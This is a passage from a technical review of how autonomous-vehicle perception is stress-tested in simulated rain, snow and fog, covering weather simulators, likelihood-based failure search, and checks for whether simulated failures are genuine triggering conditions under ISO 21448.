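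In a signal test, the network's distribution of echo strengths was very close to the real one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.27 in snow and 0.12 in rain, compared with more than 10 for a purely physical simulation. But the comparison is uneven because the network received real snowy or rainy scans and reproduced echo strengths from the same dataset, while the physical simulation came from a virtual town with different streets and cars.

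The training test gave a more modest result. Anand and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on virtual scans and tested it on the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), which contains real snow. The average precision for cars was 4.1 with physically simulated echoes and 6.0 with learned echoes. The learned echoes were more useful when added to real data. Training on 2,000 real snowy scans alone gave a score of 29.6, which rose to 30.4 with 2,000 added scans using physical echoes and to 37.7 with 2,000 using learned echoes. The team had no labelled recordings of real rain, so it tested object detection in rain only on simulated data, and that test does not show how well the detector works in real rain.

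The same team's *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) starts from real clear scans instead of a virtual town. Again the test was on the real Canadian snow:

| Training data (4,000 scans in each case) | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Clear scans from KITTI | 6.8 |
| The same kind of scans with generated snow | 28.4 |
| Half clear KITTI, half real snow | 32.6 |
| Half generated snow, half real snow | 39.5 |
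| Real snow | 47.9 |

Snow may not account for all of the large jump from 6.8 to 28.4. The network seems to have learned its snowy echoes from the Canadian recordings, so it could also have learned characteristics specific to that lidar. Anand and colleagues don't report a result with LISA's snow alone, so we don't know how much the learned part contributed. For rain, they only compare example scans by eye.

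Both networks change only the strength of the echoes. LISA still determines which points disappear and where false points appear. Missing points are the main cause of missed detections, so the most important part of the simulation for a stress test has hardly changed since 2021.

A generative world model produces the whole scan. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), researchers gave the model camera images and a written description of a highway scene, then changed only the sentence about the weather. Rain reduced the share of laser pulses with a valid return from 0.587 to 0.434, mainly by leaving gaps in the nearby road. Fog removed returns beyond 50 metres. Both patterns are plausible, and LISA's rain simulation does not include a wet road.

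The severity of the simulated weather is less convincing. Drizzle, storms and hurricanes each removed 18 to 19% of the lidar returns, while plain "rain" removed 26%. A search needs a severity setting with predictable effects, and a written prompt evidently doesn't provide one yet.

### Fog that convinces people

To test the realism of their fog simulator, Clear2Fog, Mohamed and Huang showed 22 participants two versions of 20 street scenes, one with fog from Clear2Fog and one with fog from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI, at the same visibility. The participants judged the Clear2Fog image more realistic in 93% of the comparisons.

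The detectors' scores did not reflect that preference. After training on simulated fog and then on real fog, a detector scored 0.272 with Clear2Fog and 0.279 with the older method, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge colour and overall consistency, while a detector relies on features that help it recognise objects. An unnatural blue tint that bothers people may therefore have no effect on a detector.

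Training with simulated fog alone also failed to improve detection in real fog. On 1,140 real foggy images, a detector trained on clear weather scored 0.065, one trained on fog of a single density scored 0.063, and one trained on mixed densities scored 0.059. All three scores are very low, probably in part because the real images came from a different dataset, so the lack of any benefit matters more than the small differences between them.

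Detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real fog beat one trained on real fog alone only at the right learning rate. At the default rate, they scored lower (0.245 and 0.249 against 0.255). At ten times that rate, the best Clear2Fog version reached 0.261. The largest gain, 0.0117, came from the older, less convincing fog. The comparison also favours simulated fog, because the team tried several learning rates on the test images but compared the results with a fixed baseline.

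### Weather that the models leave out

Some missing effects make simulated weather too mild. Wang and colleagues list ice, water drops and snow on the sensors among the conditions missing from existing benchmarks, and their camera images blurred when mist formed in the cold. LISA and both models by Hahner and colleagues assume a clean sensor. This may be the most dangerous omission, because a drop or a crust of ice on the window can block the same part of the view for many sweeps, and a tracker can't easily make up for such a long gap.

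LISA doesn't simulate spray either, so a search that uses it can't find failures in which spray from a lorry hides the car in front of it or looks like an obstacle in the next lane. LISA also leaves out wet roads, where reflections in the water can cause errors in both camera and lidar perception.

The simulators leave cars free of settled snow, which probably makes the lidar test too hard. Settled snow seems to make cars easier for a lidar to detect, so a test with simulated snow may report missed cars that a real lidar would find. For a camera, a snow-covered car on a white road could well be harder to detect, and the same omission would make the test too easy.

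Neither the lidar models nor Clear2Fog simulates patchy fog, though Mohamed and Huang cite camera simulators that vary fog density with random noise. Patches would suit a search over time particularly well, because a vehicle can drive from clear air into dense fog within seconds, before it can slow down.

Because these errors point in different directions, a tester can't correct for them by turning the rain rate up or down.

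### Artificial rain is an imperfect reference

Test facilities with overhead nozzles avoid some of these problems. They use real sensors and real water, and testers can keep the same target in the same place with the nozzles on and off. But the rain may not match natural rain or the setting on the control panel.

Test facilities can produce rain that is heavier or lighter than the setting, which can mislead anyone who uses them to check a simulator. Xia and colleagues cite rainfall measurements from two European facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN. At CARISSMA, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h on average. At PAVIN, settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. By the extinction formula that Kilic and colleagues use, rain of 50 mm/h weakens a laser beam about 35% more per metre than rain of 31.2 mm/h. An accurate simulation of 50 mm/h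 would therefore seem to exaggerate the effect of rain when compared with CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting.

Heavier artificial rain doesn't always disturb a lidar more. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rainfall setting rose from 20 mm/h, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size of the drops and where they fell. A simulator that reproduced the recovery would be matching the test equipment rather than the effect of heavier rain.

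In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The rain at the facility that Xia and colleagues examined followed this pattern in some places, but in others it was mostly small, slow drops, perhaps because the nozzles broke the water into mist. At the same rain rate, slower drops put more water in the laser's path, as slow snowflakes do.

The rain also varied from place to place. With the facility on a single setting labelled "drizzle", the team measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. It averaged 6.4 mm/h along one line through the area and 15.8 mm/h along another, so moving the car sideways by a metre or two could more than double the rain it was exposed to.

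Their proposed remedy is to rate each path through the artificial rain instead of the facility as a whole. At every point on a path, they compare the sizes and speeds of the drops with natural rain of the same intensity and calculate a realism score, w. The equivalent rain rate of the path is then a weighted average of the local rates R:

R_eq = Σ(w · R) / Σw

The method gives more weight to points with realistic drops. Its uncertainty band widens if the drops are unrealistic or if a lidar responds differently than it does in natural rain. To check the lidar's response, the team places a dummy 20 metres away and compares the number of lidar points on it and their average reflectivity with those in 728 recordings made in real rain.

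The best two paths had equivalent rain rates of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h. These uncertainties look too small. The spread of the first path's only nine measured points would alone give an uncertainty of about 0.6 mm/h, so the calculation seems to count interpolated points as extra measurements. The realism scores were 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 would mean a close match with natural rain, so even the best paths were only moderately realistic. The same two paths had already stood out on simple measures of evenness.

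Xia and colleagues evaluated only the "drizzle" setting, and their natural reference data end at 20 mm/h. Facilities can produce much heavier rain, but the method has no natural data to compare it with. Two of the three heavy-rain settings that Delecki and colleagues used, 30 and 40 mm/h, are also above the range of these reference data.

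## Is the most likely failure found a likely event on the road?

AST ranks failures by the probabilities in its disturbance model, so the most likely failure it finds is likely only under that model. Whether it is also likely on a road depends on where those probabilities came from. For the aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of pilots' behaviour based on radar recordings of US airspace. The probabilities in the perception tests have a much weaker basis in data.

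### The price of a missing point

In the single-car lidar test, each point on the car disappears with probability 0.1, a value that Delecki and colleagues chose for demonstration. Each missing point lowers the log-likelihood by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. AST removed 15 points, which lowers the log-likelihood by 33, and the white-box attack removed 112, which lowers it by 246. A drop of 2.3 makes a failure ten times less likely, so AST's failure is roughly 10⁹³ times more likely than the attack's under this model.

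That factor depends on the choice of 0.1 as the probability that a point goes missing. With a probability of 0.01, the 15 missing points would lower the log-likelihood by 69. With 0.5, every set of missing points would be equally likely, so the attack's failure would be as likely as AST's. AST's failure is more likely for any value below 0.5, so the ranking is reasonable, but the size of the gap can't be used to draw conclusions about real lidars.

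### The best score belongs to an untypical run

A cost of 33 units also doesn't show whether losing 15 points would be unusual. That depends on how many points the car had to begin with, which Delecki and colleagues don't report. Here are two possibilities under their model:

| Points on the car | Average number missing per sweep | Chance that none are missing | Chance that 15 or more are missing |
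|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4% | 4 in 100 million |
| 200 | 20 | 7 in 10 billion | 91% |

Losing 15 points would be almost impossible for the small car and routine for the large one, but in both cases the penalty is 33 units higher than for losing none.

If the car had 200 points, the strange part of AST's sequence would be the beginning, where no points disappear. A sweep with no missing points scores −21 and one with 20 missing points scores −65, so the search is biased toward complete sweeps. But there is only one way to lose no points and about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to lose 20, so a random sweep typically loses about 20 points and almost never keeps all 200.

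When a disturbance consists of many random numbers, a random draw is unlikely to resemble the most likely disturbance. *Bayesian inference* (2024) warns of this for high-dimensional distributions in general. *StressDream* (2026), which evaluates control policies in video world models, gives the example of normally distributed noise, where a sequence of zeros has the highest density but nearly all draws of D standard normal numbers lie about √D from zero. With 400 numbers, the natural log of the density is about 200 higher for the all-zero sequence than for an ordinary draw, yet the all-zero sequence would never occur in practice.

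A search that maximises likelihood favours runs in which the sensor data are unnaturally clean except at the moment that causes the failure. These failures are easy to interpret because the harmful disturbance stands out, but in real rain the other sweeps would be noisy too. Replaying the failure with ordinary random losses added to the clean sweeps would show whether it still occurs.

### When a stronger disturbance counts as likelier

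Julian and colleagues scored each step of their taxiing failures by the strength of the image disturbance. When each pixel could change by up to 0.040, the aircraft left the taxiway after 11 steps, and the sequence had a log-likelihood of −98.1. With a limit of 0.028, it left after 26 steps, and the log-likelihood was −125.8. The failure with the stronger disturbance was rated more likely because it took fewer steps, even though its average score per step was worse (−8.9 against −4.8).

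A shorter sequence adds up fewer penalties, which is legitimate when the penalties come from probabilities. In the three-step tracker example, the errors 2, 1 have a probability of 0.0125 whatever the third error would have been. The comparison is unreliable with densities, because their values depend on the unit of measurement. The published taxiing scores match a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, with disturbances measured in units of that standard deviation. If disturbances were measured on the 0 to 1 pixel scale instead, every density would be 100 times higher, which would add 4.6 to the score at each step. The longer sequence would gain more and would then rank as the more likely one.

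| Method of scoring | 11 steps at 0.040 | 26 steps at 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | −98.1 | −125.8 |
| On the plain pixel scale | −47.5 | −6.1 |
| Both runs extended to 26 steps | −119.4 | −125.8 |
| One strength for the whole run | −8.9 | −4.8 |

The third row is the fairest comparison if disturbances are independent. It adds 15 steps of ordinary noise to the shorter run, so a change of unit affects both scores equally. The stronger disturbance still has the better score, but by 6 units instead of 28. The last row assumes that the strength stays fixed from the start, as it might with a dirty lens, so its probability counts only once. The weaker disturbance is then about 60 times more likely.

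Sequence length also affects the rain results. AST's prediction failures came after an average of 9.46 observations of the vehicle, against 16.5 for random sampling. If every observation added the same penalty, the random failures would have total penalties 74% larger on average because they took longer. The number of drops could cause a similar distortion. Heavier rain puts more drops in the beam, so a score that adds up one density per drop has more terms at 40 mm/h than at 20 mm/h, and the choice of unit could determine which rain rate looks more likely.

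The taxiing score also leaves out the pattern of the disturbance. If each of the 128 pixels were equally likely to brighten or darken, random noise would produce the one harmful pattern with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. Including this probability would add −89 units to the score for every image, nearly as much as the published score for the whole 11-step failure.

The search also did not always find the best-scoring failure. With two choices per step, both at a strength of 0.035, tree search found a failure that scored −147.9. With six choices, including those two, it returned a worse one that scored −249.5.

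### Rain that lasts longer than a sweep

All these scores treat the disturbances at different steps as independent. This makes lasting disturbances, such as the drop that stays on a lidar's window, look too rare, and practically impossible ones look too common. Suppose that rain is either light or heavy, each half of the time, and that it changes from one sweep to the next with probability 0.001. Ten sweeps of steady heavy rain then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.999⁹, or just under 0.5, while ten sweeps that alternate between light and heavy have a probability of 0.5 × 0.001⁹, or 5 × 10⁻²⁸. A model that draws the rain independently for every sweep gives both sequences a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. A search that uses this model is therefore penalized no more for the alternating rain than for the steady rain.

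Delecki and colleagues let their search choose among three rain rates, but they don't specify whether it chose once per scene or at every step. It is reasonable to treat the falling drops themselves as independent from one sweep to the next, since each drop has moved on by then.

Sensor errors can also persist over time. In the simulated moon landing that Delecki and colleagues used to test diffusion-based sampling, the main failure pattern was a constant offset in the lander's observed position and orientation, which made it drift. The simulation drew noise independently at each of the 200 steps, so an offset could arise only when the errors fell in the same direction by chance. The lander missed its pad in about 5.6 of every 10 million random runs.

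A badly calibrated instrument has a constant offset. As a rough illustration, suppose that a landing fails whenever the average of 200 independent errors is more than 0.35 of a single error's standard deviation from zero. About 7 in 10 million landings would fail. If one error from the same distribution lasted for the whole landing, 73% would fail. The error at any one step has the same distribution in both cases, so the difference comes only from how long each error lasts.

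A tester can correct for this by scoring each disturbance by its probability given the one before it. Jumping in and out of heavy rain then carries a large penalty, while staying in it carries almost none. The tester would have to estimate these probabilities from continuous recordings, because isolated frames don't show how quickly rain or sensor errors change.

### The chance of the downpour

For a failure in rain to happen on a road, the traffic has to be in the right arrangement, it has to be raining hard enough, and the drops have to fall in a harmful pattern. The probability of the whole event is

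p(traffic) × p(rain rate, given the traffic) × p(drops, given the rain rate)

In their rain study, Delecki and colleagues take the traffic from a recording and the rain rate from a short list, and they don't describe a probability for either. Their score therefore covers only the last of the three factors.

Leaving out the probability of the rain rate can reverse a ranking of failures by likelihood. For example, one failure might occur in 1 of 100 passes through a junction in a downpour, and another in 1 of 10,000 passes through it in drizzle. A score that takes the rain rate as given ranks the downpour failure first. But if drizzle is 1,000 times as common as downpours at that junction, the drizzle failure happens ten times as often.

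Two of the three heavy-rain settings exceed any rainfall that Xia and colleagues recorded in Zhengzhou over a year. Rainfall may differ in other cities, but this suggests that many of the heavy-rain failures, found in 51.2% of scenes, require weather that a car would seldom encounter. The light-rain failures, found in 31.7% of scenes, are more relevant to everyday driving.

Lee and colleagues also left the aircraft's starting positions out of the score. They drew these positions from the radar-based model and kept them fixed during the search. For one near mid-air collision, they note that it is unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

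Such scores are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues reported a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for one encounter and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for another, and judged both encounters to be very rare in practice. The first density is larger than the probability that a simulated encounter with ACAS X ends in a near mid-air collision, which is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Reading both numbers as probabilities would make one collision seem more likely than all collisions together, but the density is for a single path from a fixed start, while the probability is a share of encounters with many different starts.

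### One path or all of them

Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure. This includes every path that fails, so even a correct probability for the best path would not be the probability of failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) calculates this probability step by step. The failure probability of a state is the sum of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, each weighted by the chance of reaching it.

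In the tracker example, a first error of 0, 1 or 2 leaves a failure probability of 0.0275, 0.16 or 0.51. The total is

0.70 × 0.0275 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.51 = 0.085

Treating the best path's 0.0156 as the risk of failure would understate the risk by a factor of more than five.

In a lidar scan the factor could be much larger. There are about 1.5 × 10²² ways to remove 15 of 200 points. If one in a million of them reversed the car's heading, a random sweep would cause this failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the probability of the particular set that AST found would be 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The probability of the failure therefore depends much more on how many sets cause it, which the search doesn't measure, than on the score of the best one.

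Engineers who calculate the reliability of structures have long used the most likely failure, or design point, as a guide to the total probability of failure. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that the region around this point often contributes a significant part of that probability when there are few random inputs. But *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) cautions that this may not hold with very many inputs. Disturbing a point cloud at every sweep clearly involves very many. A test that varies only the fog density and the speed of one car would involve few, so its most likely failure could be a good guide to the risk.

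### Noise as a specification

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a specification, which avoids the question of how likely the noise is on a real truck. A collision counts because the specification permits the noise that caused it. This is a sensible way to develop a vehicle, because the manufacturer can test a planner before choosing a sensor, and each collision is a reason to demand better sensors or improve the planner.

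A normal distribution permits errors of any size, though larger errors have lower density. The specification therefore needs a cut-off to exclude noise sequences that are too unlikely, and it might exclude AST's collisions. Their average log-likelihood is −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the collisions from diffusion-based sampling. Taken literally, this difference makes AST's collisions about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely.

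The noise may be less extreme than this suggests. For a vehicle 50 metres straight ahead, ordinary noise lowers the score by about 1.9 per step, so a score of −1,491 would correspond to roughly 780 steps. Over that many steps, errors only 1.7 times the usual size would lower the score to −2,870. This is only an estimate, because Warner and colleagues don't report the number of steps. The score also depends on the search settings. When Warner and colleagues varied these, the average score ranged from −1,186 to −7,513 for the same truck and manoeuvre.

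The diffusion-based collisions look more plausible, and Warner and colleagues describe their likelihoods as on par with those of random runs. That comparison favours the collisions, because their scores cover only the time up to impact, while the random runs are scored over the whole simulation. More importantly, the score doesn't depend on the direction of the errors. Noise that pushes the merging vehicle to the left 20 times in a row gets the same score as errors of the same sizes in random directions, although random noise would do this only about once in a million tries. A collision can therefore have an ordinary score and still be extremely rare, which is consistent with finding no collisions in 2,000 random runs.

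Real sensors could produce such a one-sided error far more often, and the specification doesn't rule it out. For a vehicle 3.5 metres to the side, the permitted standard deviation across the road is 22 centimetres. A sensor that always placed the vehicle 20 centimetres too far left would satisfy a limit on the typical size of the error. We can be sure the truck is as safe as in the simulation only if the sensor's errors, besides meeting the specification, average out as quickly as the simulated ones.

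A manufacturer could add that condition to the specification. With independent noise, the average sideways error over 20 steps would almost always stay within 15 centimetres. Engineers could check a real sensor against that limit on a test track. They could also apply it to the typical noise patterns behind AST's collisions to see which the stricter specification would still allow.

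## Do the failures found reveal genuine triggering conditions?

A tighter specification can rule out a bad sensor, but it can't rule out rain. When a search finds a failure in simulated rain, engineers need to know whether the rain itself would cause trouble on a road. A finding has to show four things before it counts as a genuine triggering condition:

- The condition can occur where the vehicle will drive.
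- Perception fails because of the condition, and not because of one exact noise sample.
- The failure leads to hazardous behaviour, such as braking too late.
- The failure recurs outside the simulation.

These criteria build on the definition of a triggering condition in ISO 21448. Rain of 30 mm/h with a slow car ahead fits that definition, but a list of raindrop positions doesn't, because nobody could recognise it on a road or design a vehicle to avoid it.

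### Why a simulated failure can be real

A simulated test feeds artificial data to real software. The detector that reversed a car's heading after losing 15 lidar points will do so again whenever it receives the same points, even if real rain never produces them. A single run can therefore expose a weakness in the software, but it doesn't establish whether real rain could trigger it.

Some of these weaknesses can also be explained without the simulator. The developers of ACAS X already knew that three aircraft could all be instructed to climb. After one failure, Julian and colleagues suspected that the gaps between centreline dashes were the cause, then confirmed the weakness from other starting points. Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of their simulated failures on a real vehicle, though not in rain or snow.

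Training on artificial disturbances can also help in real weather. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) had a neural network steer a car along a city street using camera images. With real raindrops or mud on the windscreen, sun glare or a wet road, the network failed to finish 11 of 12 drives. After further training on images with simulated disturbances, it finished all 12. The extra training also made it steer more accurately in normal conditions, so the simulated disturbances may not explain all of this large improvement.

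### Why it can be an artefact

A search can find any kind of failure, and those caused by simulator errors may be the easiest to find. Suppose that a perception system would really fail in 1 of 100,000 rainy drives and that a bug in the rain model makes it fail in 10 others. If the search is equally likely to find each of these failures, 10 out of 11 of its findings are spurious. If the developers then improve the software so that it would really fail in only one of a million drives, but leave the rain model unchanged, the spurious share rises to 99%. Simulated failures therefore become less trustworthy as the software improves, unless the simulator improves too.

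Rewarding likelihood doesn't prevent failures caused by simulator bugs, because a bug may not need unlikely noise. LISA can delete lidar points even at a rain rate close to zero, and a failure caused by those deletions could score well. Because a learning algorithm repeats whatever has earned a reward, it can spend most of its runs on one bug, while random testing encounters that bug only as often as it occurs by chance.

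### Drawing the noise again

A tester can separate the effect of the weather from that of the noise by repeating a failed run with the same traffic and rain rate but new random drops. This is easy in Delecki and colleagues' setup because the search chooses both a rain rate and random seeds, so the tester only has to replace the seeds.

Suppose AST has made the software lose a car in simulated rain of 30 mm/h. The tester runs the scene 1,000 more times at the same rain rate and counts how often the software loses that car. The tester excludes the original run from the count because the search selected it for failing.

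| Failures in 1,000 new runs | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |

If 400 runs fail, heavy rain in that scene is the likely trigger, since the software loses the car in about two of five runs without the search. If only one run fails, the original finding looks like a rare coincidence of noise, since even at the upper end of the interval only about 1 run in 180 would fail.

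The test also needs a control with the rain rate at zero. If the software loses the car nearly as often without rain, the cause is the scene or the simulator. The random baseline in the rain study took an hour for 2,000 runs, so a thousand redraws would take only about half an hour per scene.

A rare coincidence can still be harmful. If a fleet passes through similar scenes in such rain 10,000 times a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means about ten failures a year. The tester could collect more of these failures and look for a shared pattern, such as missing lidar points on the same corner of the car. A water drop on the sensor's window or a dark, wet panel might remove the same points on a real road, and either would be a much more useful trigger to test than "heavy rain".

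The random baseline of Delecki and colleagues gives a rough test of whether failures recur when the raindrops are redrawn. In heavy rain, AST found failures in 63 scenes and random sampling in about 31, so in at least 32 of AST's scenes, 2,000 random runs produced no failure. If each run used a single rain rate, about 670 of those runs had the same rate as AST's failure, and the failure rate at that setting is below roughly 0.45%. At least half of the failures in heavy rain therefore seem to depend more on particular drops than on the rain rate.

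The redraws should come from a model in which errors can persist from one sweep to the next. If the model drew each sweep's errors independently, a real and common problem, such as a water drop that stays on the sensor window, would look like a coincidence.

### A second weather model, a real recording and a physical test

If a failure still occurs in the redraws, the tester can repeat them with a second weather model. Both models need to be set to the same physical severity, such as the same extinction coefficient, because a label like "heavy rain" can mean different things in each. A failure that occurs with only one model may come from that model's errors. A failure that occurs with both isn't proven genuine, since both models may leave out the same effect, such as water on the sensor.

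The next step is to look for the same situation in real recordings. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) automate this search in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, which extends the approach that Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. The tester describes the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A program might describe a car that follows its lane and changes lanes when it gets within a certain distance of a stationary car ahead, where that distance can be anything from 1 to 15 metres.

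The algorithm tries to match the cars in the program with labelled cars in a recording. It checks whether their starting positions fit, then whether each car's manoeuvres fit the program for a required number of consecutive time steps. If they do, the tester runs the perception software on the real sensor data. In a small test with four scenarios and five nuScenes videos for each, the method was more accurate than two general-purpose vision-language models and much faster. The labels describe road users, so a tester looking for a failure in rain would need to add weather labels.

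If the search returns no match, the dataset lacks the scenario, but the failure could still be real. If the software works well on a matching recording, that is also only weak evidence that the failure isn't real, because each recording contains only one sample of real rain. Even if rain caused a failure 40% of the time, the software would have an 8% chance of handling five matching recordings without failing.

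Physical tests come last because they are slow. Kim and colleagues describe reconstructing failures on a test track as labour-intensive, and artificial rain has to be checked separately because measured rainfall can differ greatly from the control panel setting, as measurements cited by Xia and colleagues show. Ten drives would almost certainly reproduce a failure that has a 40% chance of occurring on each drive, but a team would need about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that has a 0.1% chance. Rerunning each failure in simulation with newly drawn noise first shows which ones recur often enough to test on a track.

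### 72 disturbances on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared tests on recorded data with tests on a moving car, using 72 types of camera and lidar disturbance. They first applied each disturbance to a recording of just over two minutes and measured how much it changed the software's output. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat, which drove itself at 20 km/h past parked cars on a public street. The steering network used only the camera, while a separate system, Autoware Mini, found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network.

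Results on the recording only partly predicted failures on the road. For the camera, the rank correlation between the error on the recording and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean both tests ranked the disturbances in the same order. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.61. None of the five worst camera disturbances on the recording was among the five worst on the road, but this comparison is less informative because each setting seems to have had only one drive, so dozens of settings tie for the highest failure rate.

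The share of detections the lidar system lost on a recording did not reliably predict whether the car would crash. Randomly thinning the point cloud removed 26% of the detections, yet the car completed its route even at the highest thinning strength. Random noise in the point positions removed only 6%, but one drive with this noise ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. During the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections, which Lambertenghi and colleagues consider a likely cause of the failures. An average over a recording does not show when misses occur, which supports searching over sequences, as AST does.

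The use of simplified weather models further complicates the lidar results. The team wrote these models because most of the physics-based ones were too slow for live driving, where each point cloud had to be ready within 200 milliseconds. Two snow models took 22 and 36 seconds. In the simplified versions, each point survives with a probability that falls exponentially with distance, and false points appear near the sensor.

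| Simulated weather | Time per point cloud | Detections kept on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, physics-based | 851 ms | 95.8% | too slow |
| Rain, simplified | 1.7 ms | 91.1% | failed at all three strengths |
| Fog, physics-based (two models) | 440 and 569 ms | 87.7% and 95.4% | too slow |
| Fog, simplified | 1.7 ms | 77.1% | failed at all three strengths |

The simplified rain model removed twice as many detections as the physics-based one. The two models may not have been set to the same strength, but the failures on the road could come from simulated weather that was too harsh. The lidar system may also have had little margin for error, because one mild disturbance that preserved 97% of the detections caused collisions at every strength. The failures show that lidar disturbances can make a real car crash, but they don't establish that real rain would.

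The team also tested the camera by driving in real weather. Simulated glare made the steering network fail at the three highest strengths, and real glare made it fail in all three drives. Simulated raindrops caused no failure even at the highest strength, but real raindrops caused a failure in all three drives. The drives with simulated drops covered a shorter stretch of the street, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an engineer relying on the simulated drops would have missed a genuine triggering condition.

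### Failures that disappear in a better simulator

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures in a simple simulator recur in a detailed one. They ran 592 scenarios in both, testing two systems. For the first, Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the exact positions of all obstacles, while the detailed one, CARLA, simulated the lidar and the car's physics. The second, FrenetiX, was a motion planner for a highway scenario with lane changes.

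Only 6.5% of Autoware Mini's failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one, compared with 9.3% for FrenetiX. The simulators agreed on most scenarios, but mainly on harmless ones. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, or about ten, led to failures in both.

The exact percentages are doubtful. According to the text, the simple simulator missed a failure more often than it raised a false alarm, but the percentages imply the opposite. If the calculation mixed up the two kinds of disagreement, 11.3% and 25.4% of the failures also occurred in the detailed simulator, so most would still be spurious when judged by it.

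Strict pass criteria probably account for some of the disagreement. FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended more than 2 metres from its goal, so a difference of a few centimetres between simulators could change the result. Sorokin and colleagues also repeated exactly the same scenario in both simulators, whereas Koren and colleagues let the search adjust the disturbances in the detailed simulator, and it found a collision each time. Even if a failure doesn't recur exactly in a second simulator, a similar one may therefore occur there.

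The simple simulators also missed many failures. In tests of Autoware Mini's emergency braking, 20% of the sampled scenarios that passed in the simple simulator failed in the detailed one. For FrenetiX, the figure was 16%. When another car cut in front of Autoware Mini, six searches in the simple simulator found no failure that recurred in CARLA, while searches that used CARLA from the start found an average of 129 in the same time. Tests that give the planner exact positions or simple position errors can therefore miss failures that arise in the perception software.

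Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict in which scenarios a simple simulator would agree with a detailed one. Their search runs those scenarios in the simple simulator and the rest in the detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. A tester could combine a fast and a slow weather model in the same way. However, the failures were confirmed only in the detailed simulator, and some may not occur on a real road.

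### Four published failures

None of the four best-known findings meets all the criteria, and none of the studies behind them repeated its failure outside the simulation.

| Finding | Can the condition occur? | Does it survive new noise? | Is the behaviour hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading reversed after 15 missing lidar points | unknown | unknown | unknown, as the test had no planner |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway at a gap between dashes | the gap can, but the tailored image changes are unlikely | no, random pixel noise did not cause it | yes |
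| Apollo stops in dense fog | yes, if real fog gets that dense | yes, it needs no special noise | possibly, if other traffic is close behind |
| Truck collides after recurring position errors | only if a sensor's errors lean to one side | no, 2,000 random runs had no collision | yes |

The fog comes closest to a genuine triggering condition, but it is the least surprising finding. The reversed heading and the gap between dashes are weaknesses for which a realistic trigger has yet to be found. For the gap, the trigger could be a skid mark or a puddle. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check the simulator.

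The truck's failure is harder to classify. It needs errors that point the same way for a long time, but not one exact noise sample. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that the noise patterns they found are only as reliable as the noise model, and say they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality. A test with a real sensor should first look for a lasting sideways error.

### What ISO 21448 requires next

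Once a manufacturer has identified a triggering condition, ISO 21448 requires it to assess whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, the standard's remedies include changing the system, restricting its use and handing control to the driver. If the software loses track of a car in heavy rain, for example, the remedy could be a self-cleaning sensor window, a lower top speed in rain or a request for the driver to take over. The manufacturer then tests the scenario as a known one. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the manufacturer must also argue that the system is safe enough to release, and then monitor it in the field.

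The record of a triggering condition should include the scene. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving model under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Recording only "heavy rain" would likewise be too restrictive in some scenes, since rain that hides a slow car on a motorway may be harmless in a car park.

A detector that meets its performance target in clear weather may not meet it in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a lidar detector that meets a target under one condition also meets it under another. A tester could use this test to check whether a remedy works in the rain that caused the original failure.

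Some tools skip the checks. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) flags a simulated scene as an unknown hazardous scenario as soon as the navigation software violates a safety limit, and treats the scene's layout as the triggering condition. This collects candidates quickly, but if as few of them survive checking as in the comparison by Sorokin and colleagues, most entries in the safety file will describe artifacts of the simulator rather than real triggering conditions.

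### When a search finds nothing

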